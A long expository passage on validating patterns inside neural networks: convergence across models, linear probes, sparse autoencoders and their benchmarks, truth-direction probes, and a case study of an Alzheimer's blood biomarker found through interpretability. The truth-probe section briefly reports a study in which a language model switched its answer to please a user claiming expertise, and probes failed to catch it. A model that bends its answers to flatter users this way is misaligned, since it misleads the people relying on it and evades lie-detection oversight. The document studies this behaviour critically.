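They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with captions. Before correction, CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. Another measure still showed an upward trend after correction. It finds the ten inputs nearest to a given input in each network and counts how many appear on both lists, where chance alone would give an overlap of about 1 per cent. Better models increasingly matched in which inputs they placed close together, but not in the distances between them.

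The agreement is real, and the models reached it from very different kinds of data, but it may not come from nature alone. People choose what to photograph and how to describe it, so human habits of classification could shape both the pictures and the text. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on similar grounds to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence, and warns that the hypothesis may be based on a spurious correlation rather than genuine representation.

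Shuffling also can't remove agreement caused by the networks' design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models on 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA was 0.864 between untrained networks, which have random settings, and 0.612 between trained ones. Width may have inflated both figures, but untrained networks of similar design can also resemble each other because they transform the same text in similar ways. A fair test of agreement therefore needs untrained networks as a second baseline.

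Usama and Chang also found that models were more alike on problems most of them failed (0.897) than on problems most of them solved (0.830), though the reverse was true in mathematics. They calculated these scores from only 201 and 224 problems without correcting for chance, so the exact values mean little. The measure based on nearest neighbours, which width hardly affects, also showed greater similarity on the problems most models failed.

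### Shared data, shared design and shared mistakes

*Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules and materials, whose inputs included chemical formulas written as text, the positions of atoms and protein sequences. On materials like those in the training data, the better a model predicted energies, the more its representations resembled the best model's, while weak models differed from one another. One would expect this if the good models had found something real.

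On large molecules unlike the training data, however, nearly all the models performed poorly but still represented almost the same information. On familiar materials, models with the same training data were more alike than models with the same design, but on the unfamiliar molecules they grouped by design. Models can therefore agree closely because they share training data or a design, even when they miss what matters.

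One family of models, MACE-OFF, predicted the energies of small molecules well but was not much like the other good models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it had found a solution that works only for such molecules, and point out that a competing model did better on a broader chemical test. That test is better evidence than the lack of resemblance, because MACE-OFF was trained on a different dataset from the others, which could make it look unusual even if what it had learned was sound.

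Agreement on correct answers is weak evidence about whether models are independent. Two models that each get 90 per cent of four-choice questions right, with unrelated errors, will agree about 81 per cent of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts only the questions that both models got wrong. Among 71 models, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, where random choice would give 33 per cent. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers allowed for company and design. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions, and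 names overlapping training data as one likely cause.

Agreement among three models from three companies is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent sources. But models can share errors without sharing a flaw. If the answer key is wrong, accurate models will give the same correct answer and all be marked wrong. And when an unlikely event happens, all sensible forecasters will have given it a low probability, so they will all seem to have made the same error.

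Disagreement between models can be just as hard to interpret as agreement. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared networks that had different training histories but were matched for accuracy. The networks still had measurably different internal representations and gave different answers on about 3 per cent of cases. *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) cites a comparison of five separately trained copies of the language model GPT-2, in which only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons met the researchers' standard for appearing in all five. The remaining neurons may still carry information about real things, because networks can divide the same information among their neurons in different ways.

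### Choosing the shift and the second method

A faint pattern in tissue slides could be grain left by one scanner or a fine texture in diseased cells. A good test is one that an artifact would probably fail and a real feature would probably pass.

| Change | If it is scanner grain | If it is cell texture |
|---|---|---|
| More slides from the same scanner | Still predicts | Still predicts |
| Heavy blurring | Stops predicting | Stops predicting |
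| An equally sharp scanner of another make | Stops predicting | Still predicts |

Only the new scanner can distinguish a real texture from an artifact. Real tests are less clear-cut, but they still depend on how likely the result is under each explanation. Suppose a researcher thinks the two explanations are equally likely, and estimates that a real texture would survive the change of scanner 90 per cent of the time and an artifact 30 per cent. A pass raises the probability that the texture is real to 75 per cent, and a failure lowers it to 12.5 per cent. If blurring would destroy either kind of pattern 70 per cent of the time, neither result changes the probability.

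Researchers can check such estimates by running the same test on patterns they already understand. On chest X-rays, the cloudy patches should still predict pneumonia at a new hospital, while the mark in the corner should stop predicting it. If the cloudy patches also stop predicting it, perhaps because the new hospital's doctors define pneumonia differently, then researchers can't infer where the unexplained texture comes from when it fails the same test.

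Which second learning method to use depends on what might have produced the artifact. If the images may be responsible, training another network on them won't help, however different its design. If the network may be responsible, the design or the training objective has to change. Buckner notes that until researchers know which settings produce which kinds of feature, they can't be sure which settings to vary. They can vary many things at once, but if the pattern doesn't reappear, it's hard to tell which change was responsible, so this works better for confirming a pattern than for rejecting it.

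Data from different instruments offers a stronger kind of independence. *The Platonic Universe* (2025) proposes astronomy as a test of whether models converge, because different instruments observe the same galaxies and physics connects what they record. In medicine, a CT scan of the same patient uses a different machine and forms the image differently, so a grain peculiar to the X-ray detector won't appear in it. If a model trained only on CT scans finds a matching texture in the same part of the lung, that is much better evidence that the texture is real than agreement from ten more networks trained on the original X-rays.

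## Checking regularities found inside a model

Even if the texture at the edge of the lung is a real sign of pneumonia, the network whose scores drew attention to it may be responding to something else. To find out, researchers look inside the network. Each layer turns its input into a list of numbers, often several thousand, and passes the list to the next layer. Researchers search these numbers, the network's *internal activity*, for patterns that correlate with a familiar concept, such as a patient's sex or the truth of a sentence, and name the pattern after the concept. The name can be wrong for all the reasons a supposed sign of disease can be, and the pattern may have no effect on the network's output.

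### Reading a property with a probe

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from a model's internal activity. Building one takes four steps.

1. Collect inputs with known labels, such as sentences marked true or false.
2. Run them through the model, leaving the model unchanged, and record the activity at one layer.
3. Train the probe to predict the labels from some of these records.
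4. Test it on the rest.

The simplest kind is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the activity $h$ by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

The weights $w$ define a direction in the space of possible activity, and the probe's output depends only on how far the activity lies along that direction. This is why researchers talk about a "truth direction" in a language model.

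How well a probe predicts a property from a model's activations depends partly on the probe and its training data, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out. Researchers usually say that a high score means the model has learned something about the property. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) train linear probes on 1,116 sentences about cities, with 4,096 numbers for each sentence. When there are more numbers per sentence than sentences, a linear probe can nearly always fit any labels perfectly, even labels from coin tosses, a problem that testing on held-out sentences exposes.

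Testing a probe on held-out sentences doesn't rule out memorising if the same words appeared in its training sentences. Suppose a probe is trained to read each word's part of speech from the model's activity. If the activity only records which word is present, a powerful probe can memorise that "cat" is a noun and "run" is a verb, and score well on new sentences. Hewitt and Liang introduced *control tasks* in 2019 to catch this. The researcher gives each word a random label, so that "cat" might always be 4 and "run" always 2, and trains the same kind of probe to predict the labels. The model can't have learned them, so any success comes from the probe's memorising. A probe that gets 97 per cent on parts of speech and 95 per cent on random labels is poor evidence about the model. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) reports that researchers who use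 this baseline accept a kind of probe only if it fails the control task.

### Splitting activity into features

A probe can find only properties that somebody has thought to label, whereas a *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. It rewrites a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The method is based on the idea that a network can represent more features than there are numbers in its activity, by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at once. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

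1. Take the activity $x$ at one layer, say 2,304 numbers.
2. An *encoder* calculates a score $z_j$ for each of, say, 73,728 features, and sets all but a few of the scores to zero.
3. A *decoder* holds a direction $d_j$ for each feature. It multiplies each direction by its score and adds them up to rebuild the activity:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j z_j d_j.$$

4. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to keep $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while using few features.
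5. A person or a language model reads the texts that give a feature its highest scores, and names the feature after what they have in common.

Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few features, but it doesn't check whether the network relies on the directions it finds. Features are also too easy to name, because anyone who looks for a theme in fifteen texts will probably find one.

A larger set of directions is also more likely to include one that looks meaningful by chance. Suppose a model's activity varies equally in 100 independent directions, and cheerful and gloomy texts differ by five standard deviations along one of them. Classifying texts by that direction is right 99.4 per cent of the time. If we draw 73,728 directions at random, the closest to it will have a cosine of about 0.4 with it, where 1 means the two directions are the same and 0 means they are perpendicular. Classifying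 texts by this random direction alone is right about 84 per cent of the time, so it would look like a "mood feature" even though training did not produce it.

### Three conditions for representation

When does a pattern of activity represent a property, such as a word's being a noun? Harding takes three conditions that many philosophers of cognitive science accept:

- the activity carries information about the property;
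- the model uses that information to do its task;
- the activity can misrepresent the property.

Harding offers these three criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition, and accepts that activity can meet them to different degrees. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) adopt the same criteria in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

A model's activity carries information about a property if some probe can use it to predict the property well on new inputs. Control tasks help rule out kinds of probe that could succeed by memorising. The probe's loss also gives a lower limit on the amount of information. For example, if half the sentences are true, there is one bit of uncertainty about each before looking at the activity. If a probe's average loss on new sentences is 0.3 bits, the activity carries at least 0.7 bits about truth. A probe that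 fails doesn't show that the information is missing, because another kind of probe might find it.

A researcher can test whether a model uses information about a property by changing the model's internal activity and observing the output. Harding's rule is to reduce the information about the property, leave everything else alone, and check whether the model performs its task worse. Reducing the information and leaving everything else alone are both difficult. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the information, so deleting what one probe detects may leave information the model uses. One common method is to train a linear probe, delete the probe's direction, train another on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe can detect the property. A non-linear probe can sometimes still detect it.

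Deleting information about one property without disturbing others is hard because the same numbers carry information about many properties. Harding imagines the language model BERT filling the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us". BERT correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave". A researcher deletes the information about singular and plural, the difference disappears, and the researcher concludes that BERT was using that information. But the deletion may also have scrambled information about which noun goes with the verb. To guard against this, the researcher can check that probes for other properties still give the same results, and that deleting the same number of random directions does less damage.

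Researchers can look for misrepresentation in a model's errors. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes BERT's internal activity until probes classify the word as a noun. If BERT then classifies the sentence as grammatical, its original activity had misrepresented the word. If that activity had carried no information about parts of speech, there would have been no misrepresentation to correct.

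*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops this third condition. It argues that representation and misrepresentation don't by themselves explain a model's successes and failures, so a test for representation doesn't need to include the possibility of error. It also objects that tying representation to one task makes the resulting claims less general. The model's errors are useful evidence either way, because when the model answers correctly, a probe that tracks the facts gives the same result as one that tracks the model's version of them.

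### Race in a network trained to find disease

Since networks can predict race from chest X-rays, a disease network might let race influence its diagnoses. Researchers have looked into this by probing disease networks for race. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, examined how much such a probe can establish. They trained a network to detect 14 conditions, froze it, and replaced its last layer with a new one trained to predict race. Then they did the same with three other networks. These are the AUCs on X-rays from Stanford's CheXpert collection, for distinguishing each group from the others:

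| What the frozen network had learned | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, from all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, from White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random settings) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The probe did just as well on the photograph network, which had never processed an X-ray during training and so can't have learned to detect race in one. Even a random network passes on much of the information in its input. The score of 0.78 therefore shows that X-rays contain information about race and that a probe can extract it, but it shows hardly anything about what the network learned from diagnosing disease.

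A network can also carry information that doesn't affect its output. Suppose it stores two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and calculates its disease score as $a + b$, while $a - b$ indicates the patient's race. A probe can read race perfectly from the two numbers, but changing $a - b$ while keeping $a + b$ the same leaves every disease score unchanged. Glocker and colleagues conclude that a successful probe is necessary but not sufficient to show that a network uses race.

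They looked for other signs that the disease network uses race. A network they trained to predict disease, sex and race together was no better at finding disease, although its AUC for race was about 0.17 higher than the probe's. In plots of the disease network's activity, patients did not visibly separate by race along the direction that distinguished sick from healthy, but younger patients clustered with the healthy ones. Statistical tests did show some differences between racial groups in the disease scores. In a test set balanced for age and disease, the network also detected fluid around the lungs in 72 per cent of affected Black patients and 78 per cent of affected White patients. The researchers found no strong evidence that the network uses race, but they warn that plots can miss weak links.

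None of these tests altered the network's activity, so by Harding's standard it is still an open question whether the disease network uses the information about race. A more direct experiment would be to delete the directions that encode race from the network, delete random directions for comparison, and measure which deletion affects the diagnoses more.

### Sparse autoencoders on data with known features

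Nobody has a list of a language model's real features, so it is hard to tell whether a sparse autoencoder has found them. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features and built each example by adding up about 20 of them. They trained four sparse autoencoder designs on the examples, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number to use per example. They counted a true feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some learned direction was above 0.8.

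In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the activity, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. Those three could still rebuild the activity fairly well because nearly all the features they found were common ones. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues chose, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all occurrences.

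The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43 per cent of the features. When all the features were equally common, it recovered 99.9 per cent, while another design, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200. The three unsuccessful designs still explained about 67 per cent of the variance in that test. So the method can work, but you can't tell from the explained variance when it has.

### Partly random baselines

For real activity, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained sparse autoencoders with versions that they had partly prevented from learning.

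- **Frozen decoder.** Each feature's direction is random and never changes. The encoder can still learn when to use it.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that determine which texts switch a feature on are random. Only the threshold for switching on and the decoder can learn.

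If the usual tests measure whether a sparse autoencoder has found meaningful features, the trained versions should win easily. Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. The paper summarises the comparison as follows:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activity | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
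| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For the interpretability score, one language model describes a feature from up to 15 texts that switch it on strongly. Another uses the description to predict which of 100 further texts switch it on. Random guessing would score 0.5. The probing test classifies texts by a single feature, the one whose scores differ most between the two classes.

In the causal editing test, researchers change the language model's activity as it processes a sentence such as "Paris is in France". They replace some of the feature scores for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and let the model continue. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

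This last comparison matters most because researchers test whether a model uses a feature by changing the activity and watching the output. An edit can succeed even if the model doesn't rely on what was changed, though researchers have treated success as a sign that it does. A training procedure chooses which of the tens of thousands of features to swap, and a large set of directions can be combined to push the activity almost anywhere, whether or not the model uses them individually. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an explanation that gives the same outputs as a model from one that matches its internal steps. A successful edit with partly random features could at best support the first kind of explanation.

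The soft-frozen version, which produced most of the near-matches, is less random than it sounds. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction and still reach 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start. In the example of cheerful and gloomy texts, a cosine of 0.6 with the right direction is enough to classify 93 per cent of the texts correctly. The stricter baselines often did worse. Causal editing scored 0.57 to 0.62 with a frozen decoder, against 0.72 to 0.74 with full training, and only about 30 per cent of the features from a frozen encoder had interpretability scores above 0.7. In one probing setting, though, a completely frozen decoder matched full training at 0.70.

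Learning good directions does help, but a fully trained set of directions and one tied to a random start score almost the same on several standard tests. Korznikov and colleagues describe their result as a criticism of how the field evaluates sparse autoencoders (SAEs), "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

### How reliable are the benchmarks?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined the tests in SAEBench, the standard collection, and found that two failed badly. The first, *spurious correlation removal*, starts with a deliberately biased classifier, such as one trained on data where every doctor is a man, and measures how much of the bias disappears when researchers switch off the features linked to gender. The second, *targeted probe perturbation*, switches off the features that matter most for one class and checks that the classifiers for other classes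 are unharmed. In some settings, both scores fell as training went on, as if an untrained sparse autoencoder were better than a trained one.

Chanin also ran each test five times on the same sparse autoencoder to see how much the score varied by chance. The autoencoder came from the same layer of the same language model as the table above, so we can use this variation to judge some of the gaps there. Two single runs of the probing test must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, so the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 could be chance. For interpretability the threshold is 0.016, so the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is probably real, though small.

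These thresholds don't account for random variation between training runs. Chanin trained four similar variants from three random starting points each, and only 7 of 34 measurements distinguished the variants with confidence. On several of the others, a different variant scored best for each starting point. The most reliable test was a version of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5.

### Do the same features come back?

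If a sparse autoencoder discovers features that were already in the model, a second one trained on the same activity should discover them too. But Paulo and Belrose found that two sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random starting points learned substantially different features.

Training a sparse autoencoder on more data can make its features more stable. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained sparse autoencoders on different amounts of activity and compared their features with those of a reference version trained on 500 million tokens, or pieces of text. For one design, 2 per cent of the features had a close match in the reference version after 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent did after 50 million. The scores for rebuilding the activity and for probing barely changed. A sparse autoencoder can therefore do well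 on these tests long before its individual features stabilise.

The method's defenders reply that unstable features need not be noise. Ghosh and colleagues report that Lan and colleagues found that different sets of features span similar spaces. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features fall into small groups, and that each group covers much the same space in every run. Similarly, two surveyors can describe the same field if one measures north and east and the other measures north-east and north-west. Their measurements differ, but they agree about where everything is. This is a good defence of claims about a group of features, but it doesn't support a claim that one feature in the group is the model's own unit for a concept such as kindness, since another run would divide the space differently.

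A feature named after a meaning should respond to that meaning however it is worded. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with paraphrases. In sparse autoencoders for the language model GPT-2, common features nearly always stayed on. Rare features stayed on 65.0 per cent of the time in the smallest autoencoder and 58.5 per cent in a larger one, although large autoencoders are popular because they find rare features. The main cause was the number of features allowed on at once. Raising it from 32 to 128 lowered the rate for rare features from 64.5 to 49.7 per cent, but improved the reconstruction of the model's activity.

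The extra places go to features with weak scores, so a slight change of wording can push one of them below a competitor. Adding a training objective that keeps the original features ahead of their competitors raised the survival of rare features by 8.83 percentage points. Some rare features may respond to particular wording, and these should switch off when the text is paraphrased.

### A probe for truth

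Researchers want to know when a language model is saying something it treats as false. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity. Levinstein and Herrmann replied in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024) that such probes fail in elementary ways, for example when a sentence includes "not". *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) quotes Marks and Tegmark's interpretation of these failures, that the probes may have found other features that correlate with truth in the training data.

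Poulis and colleagues show where in the network this happens. They trained a probe at each of the 32 layers of a Llama model on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", then tested it on statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". From the fourth layer to the tenth, the probes were almost perfect on the plain statements but had an AUC near 0 on the negated ones, meaning they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. We would expect this if the probes had learned whether the city and the country belong together. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of statement.

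A probe trained to judge statements about how many of two cities are in a given country scored only 0.57 when the list had five cities. The information was there, because a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82.

In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the misleading cues. Three small language models answered trivia questions. An ordinary probe learns to predict whether an answer is correct, so if correct answers tend to be short, it can learn to rely on length. The researchers instead added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained a probe to predict whether the added word was right. Short answers then appear equally often with both labels, so length alone can't predict the label. They trained both kinds of probe on one collection of questions, TriviaQA, and tested them on two others without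 retraining.

| Language model and labels | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, ordinary | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Gemma, added word | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Llama, ordinary | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Llama, added word | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Qwen, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Qwen, added word | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

On the new collections, the probe with the added word had a higher AUC than the ordinary probe in five of six cases. For Gemma and Llama, the ordinary probe did better on the familiar questions and worse on the new ones, which would be expected if it relied on local cues. But the two kinds of probe also read the activity at different points in the text, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

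The new labelling doesn't completely rule out length as an explanation either. Suppose 70 per cent of correct answers are short and 70 per cent of wrong ones are long. A probe that predicts "True" after short answers and "False" after long ones will be right 70 per cent of the time. A linear probe can't combine length and the added word in this way unless the language model has already combined them, so the linear probes are safer evidence than the non-linear ones in the table. The best linear method on TriviaQA had lower AUCs there, between 0.61 and 0.71, and scored between 0.56 and 0.70 on the new collections. Some information about correctness seems to carry over, but not enough for a dependable lie detector.

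Another check is whether the model uses the pattern. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested this in a much larger Llama model with five kinds of truth: definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of them worked well on the others. They then pushed the model's activity along the directions they had found. Directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, but the general direction made it slightly worse. They suggest that the model may contain a general truth signal without using it to produce true answers.

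The model may also have no single signal for truth. The general direction came from training one probe on every kind of statement. If truth about facts shows up along one axis and truth about fiction along another, a probe pointing halfway between them can detect both, even though its direction is only the sum of two separate signals.

Errors and lies are the hardest test because a model's output, what it treats as true and what is true can differ. Ying and colleagues recorded a model's answers to science questions, then asked again with a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. They kept the cases where the model switched to the user's answer. Probes trained on the five kinds of truth did little better than guessing at identifying these cases. The researchers treat the switches as lies, but a model might also switch because it takes an expert's opinion as evidence. If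 so, a probe that classifies the new answer as true would be working properly.

A probe for what the model treats as true should sometimes disagree with the facts, so a perfect score for factual accuracy would be suspicious. Cronbach and Meehl raised the same suspicion about an intelligence test item that tracks age too closely. Researchers could collect false statements that a model repeats however the question is worded, and check whether the probe classifies them as true. They could then shift the model's internal activity towards "false" and see whether it stops repeating them.

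## Turning the regularity into a hypothesis and testing it

Looking inside a network can suggest which property it responds to. That suggestion becomes a claim about the world once researchers can measure the property without the network and say which result would count against the claim. For example, checking that "feature 4,127 is active in people with Alzheimer's disease" requires the network. If the feature seems to respond to short pieces of DNA in blood, the claim could instead be that people with Alzheimer's have more of them than other people do. Any well-equipped laboratory can measure this, and the claim is false if there is no such difference.

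Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026) turns a regularity into a hypothesis step by step. Goodfire, a company that sells tools for examining neural networks, applied them to Pleiades, a model that another company, Prima Mente, had built and used to detect Alzheimer's from blood samples. Goodfire concluded that the model relies mainly on the lengths of DNA fragments, and proposed fragment length as a new *biomarker*, a measurable sign of a disease.

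### DNA fragments in blood

When cells die, enzymes cut up their DNA, and some of the pieces circulate in the blood as *cell-free DNA*. The enzymes cut mostly between nucleosomes, the protein spools that DNA winds around inside a cell, because the spools protect the DNA wrapped around them. About 147 base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, wrap around each spool, and a short stretch links one spool to the next. Most fragments in healthy people's blood are therefore about 167 base pairs long, or a multiple of that.

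Many cells also attach small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to some of the DNA letters. This *methylation* helps control which genes are active. Its pattern differs between cell types, so it can help show which type of cell a fragment came from. A disease that kills brain cells or disturbs immune cells might change the methylation of the fragments in the blood, their lengths, or both.

Cancer researchers have studied fragment length for over 25 years. Earlier work on Alzheimer's had linked the disease to methylation but not to fragment length, and Goodfire expected methylation to be the main signal.

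### What Goodfire found in the model

Prima Mente trained Pleiades on 1.9 trillion units of data, each representing a letter of DNA or a methyl group. To detect Alzheimer's, Prima Mente then added a classifier that combines the model's internal activity for many DNA fragments, first within each region of the genome and then across regions. It trained the classifier on 81 people from an Oxford University study. About half had a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's, and the patients and controls were well matched for age and sex.

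The data contained over 30 billion fragments, or about 370 million per person. That is enough to measure each person's blood precisely, but it can't make up for the small number of people, because the 40 patients may happen to differ from the 41 controls in some irrelevant way.

Goodfire first used probes to read information from the last layer of Pleiades. The probes read methylation and fragment length accurately, but were less accurate on where in the genome a fragment came from. A network can carry information without using it, so Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and applied *gradient attribution*, which estimates how much a slight change in each feature would change the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

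The autoencoder was a BatchTopK, one of the designs that recovered few of the true features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. This would be a serious problem if the medical claim depended on the nine features being the model's real units. It matters less here because Goodfire could use the features as a hint and then test fragment length directly, by counting the letters in each fragment.

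Goodfire also plotted the model's activity for fragments of different lengths and found that they lay along a smooth U-shaped curve. Goodfire suggests that the model treats biologically important lengths specially, but the evidence is unclear because Goodfire reports in one part of the study that the curve bends least near 167 base pairs, and in another that it bends most at 147 and 167. A model might also treat 167 specially just because it is the most common length in the data, whether or not it is related to Alzheimer's.

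### Distilling the model into eleven measurements

Goodfire next tried to *distil* the model, which here means replacing it with a much simpler classifier that uses only measurements people understand. It chose seven measures of fragment length, including the mean, the median and the share of fragments in certain size ranges. It calculated each one in 354 regions of the genome where methylation distinguishes four cell types relevant to the disease, which gave 7 × 354 = 2,478 candidate measurements.

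With so many candidate measurements and so few people, some measurements will separate patients from controls by luck. A useless measurement has an expected AUC of 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.065 in a group of 40 patients and 41 controls. If all 2,478 candidates were useless and unrelated to one another, the best would typically have an AUC of about 0.73.

To reduce this risk, Goodfire used *bootstrapping*. A bootstrap sample consists of 81 people drawn at random from the original 81, with repeats allowed, so some people appear more than once and about 30 don't appear at all. Goodfire drew 100 such samples, selected the most useful measurements in each, and kept the 11 it had selected at least 90 times. These came from all four cell types, and many measured the share of fragments too short to wrap fully around a nucleosome.

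Bootstrapping removes measurements that depend on a few unusual people. It is less effective against a coincidence that runs through the whole group, because every bootstrap sample comes from the same 81 people. It also does not protect against confounders. If the clinic stored all the patients' blood for longer than the controls', the resulting difference would appear in all 100 bootstrap samples.

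The final classifier was a logistic regression, which uses the same formula as a linear probe but with eleven inputs instead of thousands. Even eleven is a lot for 81 people, since there are only about four patients for each weight the classifier has to learn. Goodfire reports strong performance on the training group and moderate performance on new people.

Several of the selected regions lie near genes with a known or plausible role in Alzheimer's. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the search started with regions chosen for their relevance to the disease. A fairer test would be to count how many such genes lie near the regions Goodfire rejected.

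If the simple classifier works, fragment length predicts the diagnosis. Pleiades may not use length in the same way, though, because two classifiers can be equally accurate and still make mistakes about different patients. Researchers could check this by comparing the two classifiers' scores for each person. They could also equalise the fragment lengths in the input and see whether Pleiades stops detecting the disease.

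### The test on 25 people

Goodfire ran the test on 25 people from another study, OPTIMA. They differed from the first group mainly in age and in how doctors had made the diagnosis, and staff may also have collected and sequenced their blood differently. Goodfire put methylation and estimates of how much DNA came from each cell type through the same selection process. It also tried the final combined classifier on people with Parkinson's disease.

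| What the classifier used | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell-type estimates | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |
| All three, tested on Parkinson's | 0.51 | 0.41 to 0.62 |

The intervals are wide because there are only 25 people. If 12 of them had Alzheimer's, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 pairs of a patient and a control, and moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by about 0.08.

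Even so, luck does not explain the 0.78 very well. A useless classifier would score that high on 25 people only about 1 per cent of the time, or nearly 3 per cent if it had three attempts. The result is therefore reasonable evidence that fragment length predicted the diagnosis in this second group.

Goodfire also claims that fragment length generalises better than methylation. Testing this requires an estimate of the uncertainty in the difference between their AUCs, which is 0.23. If we treat the two results as independent, the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −0.09 to 0.55, so the data are compatible with no difference. But the results aren't independent, because both classifiers scored the same 25 people, so overlap between their separate intervals isn't enough to decide whether the AUCs differ. The right calculation would resample those people, compute both AUCs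 each time and measure how much the difference varies. This might well give a narrower interval. A study would need roughly 100 test subjects to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of this size.

The gain from combining all three kinds of measurement is even smaller. The rise from 0.78 to 0.84 is less than the effect of moving one patient, although Goodfire calls the measurements "additive".

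Methylation may still be a good sign of Alzheimer's despite the AUC of 0.55, because Goodfire used simple summaries, such as the average methylation in each region, and learned from 81 people. *Circulating Cell-Free DNA Methylation Profiles Enable Disease-Specific Detection* (Pollard, Saito and colleagues, 2025) presents a detailed map of methylation in six types of nerve and support cell and reports that it can be used to detect Alzheimer's from blood. A fair comparison would test the best method of each kind on the same new patients.

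The Parkinson's result is the sort of evidence Cronbach and Meehl asked for, the absence of a correlation where the hypothesis predicts none. If the classifier responded to any brain damage, or to illness in general, it should have detected Parkinson's too. But it might also have failed because a different laboratory prepared those samples. To rule that out, Goodfire would need Alzheimer's patients whose blood went through the same laboratory as the Parkinson's patients'. If the classifier detected Alzheimer's there and still missed Parkinson's, the case that it is specific to Alzheimer's would be much stronger.

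### What blood handling does to fragment length

Goodfire says that fragment length may predict Alzheimer's because it tracks the disease or because it correlates with a confounder, and that its methods can't distinguish between these explanations. The most obvious possible confounder is what happens to the blood between collection and sequencing.

Handling a blood sample can shift its DNA fragment lengths in either direction. Blood cells that burst in the tube release long, uncut DNA. Markus, Contente-Cuomo and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis*, studied 219 clinical samples and found that the median share of DNA in short fragments was 91.1 per cent in samples that staff had processed at once and 82.5 per cent in archived ones. Enzymes in the tube can also keep cutting the DNA. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Clinical Chemistry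 Plasma as a Source for Liquid Biopsies*, found that fragments became steadily shorter when blood stood at room temperature in tubes containing heparin, which stops clotting. The lengths hardly changed in refrigerated heparin tubes or in tubes containing EDTA, another anticoagulant.

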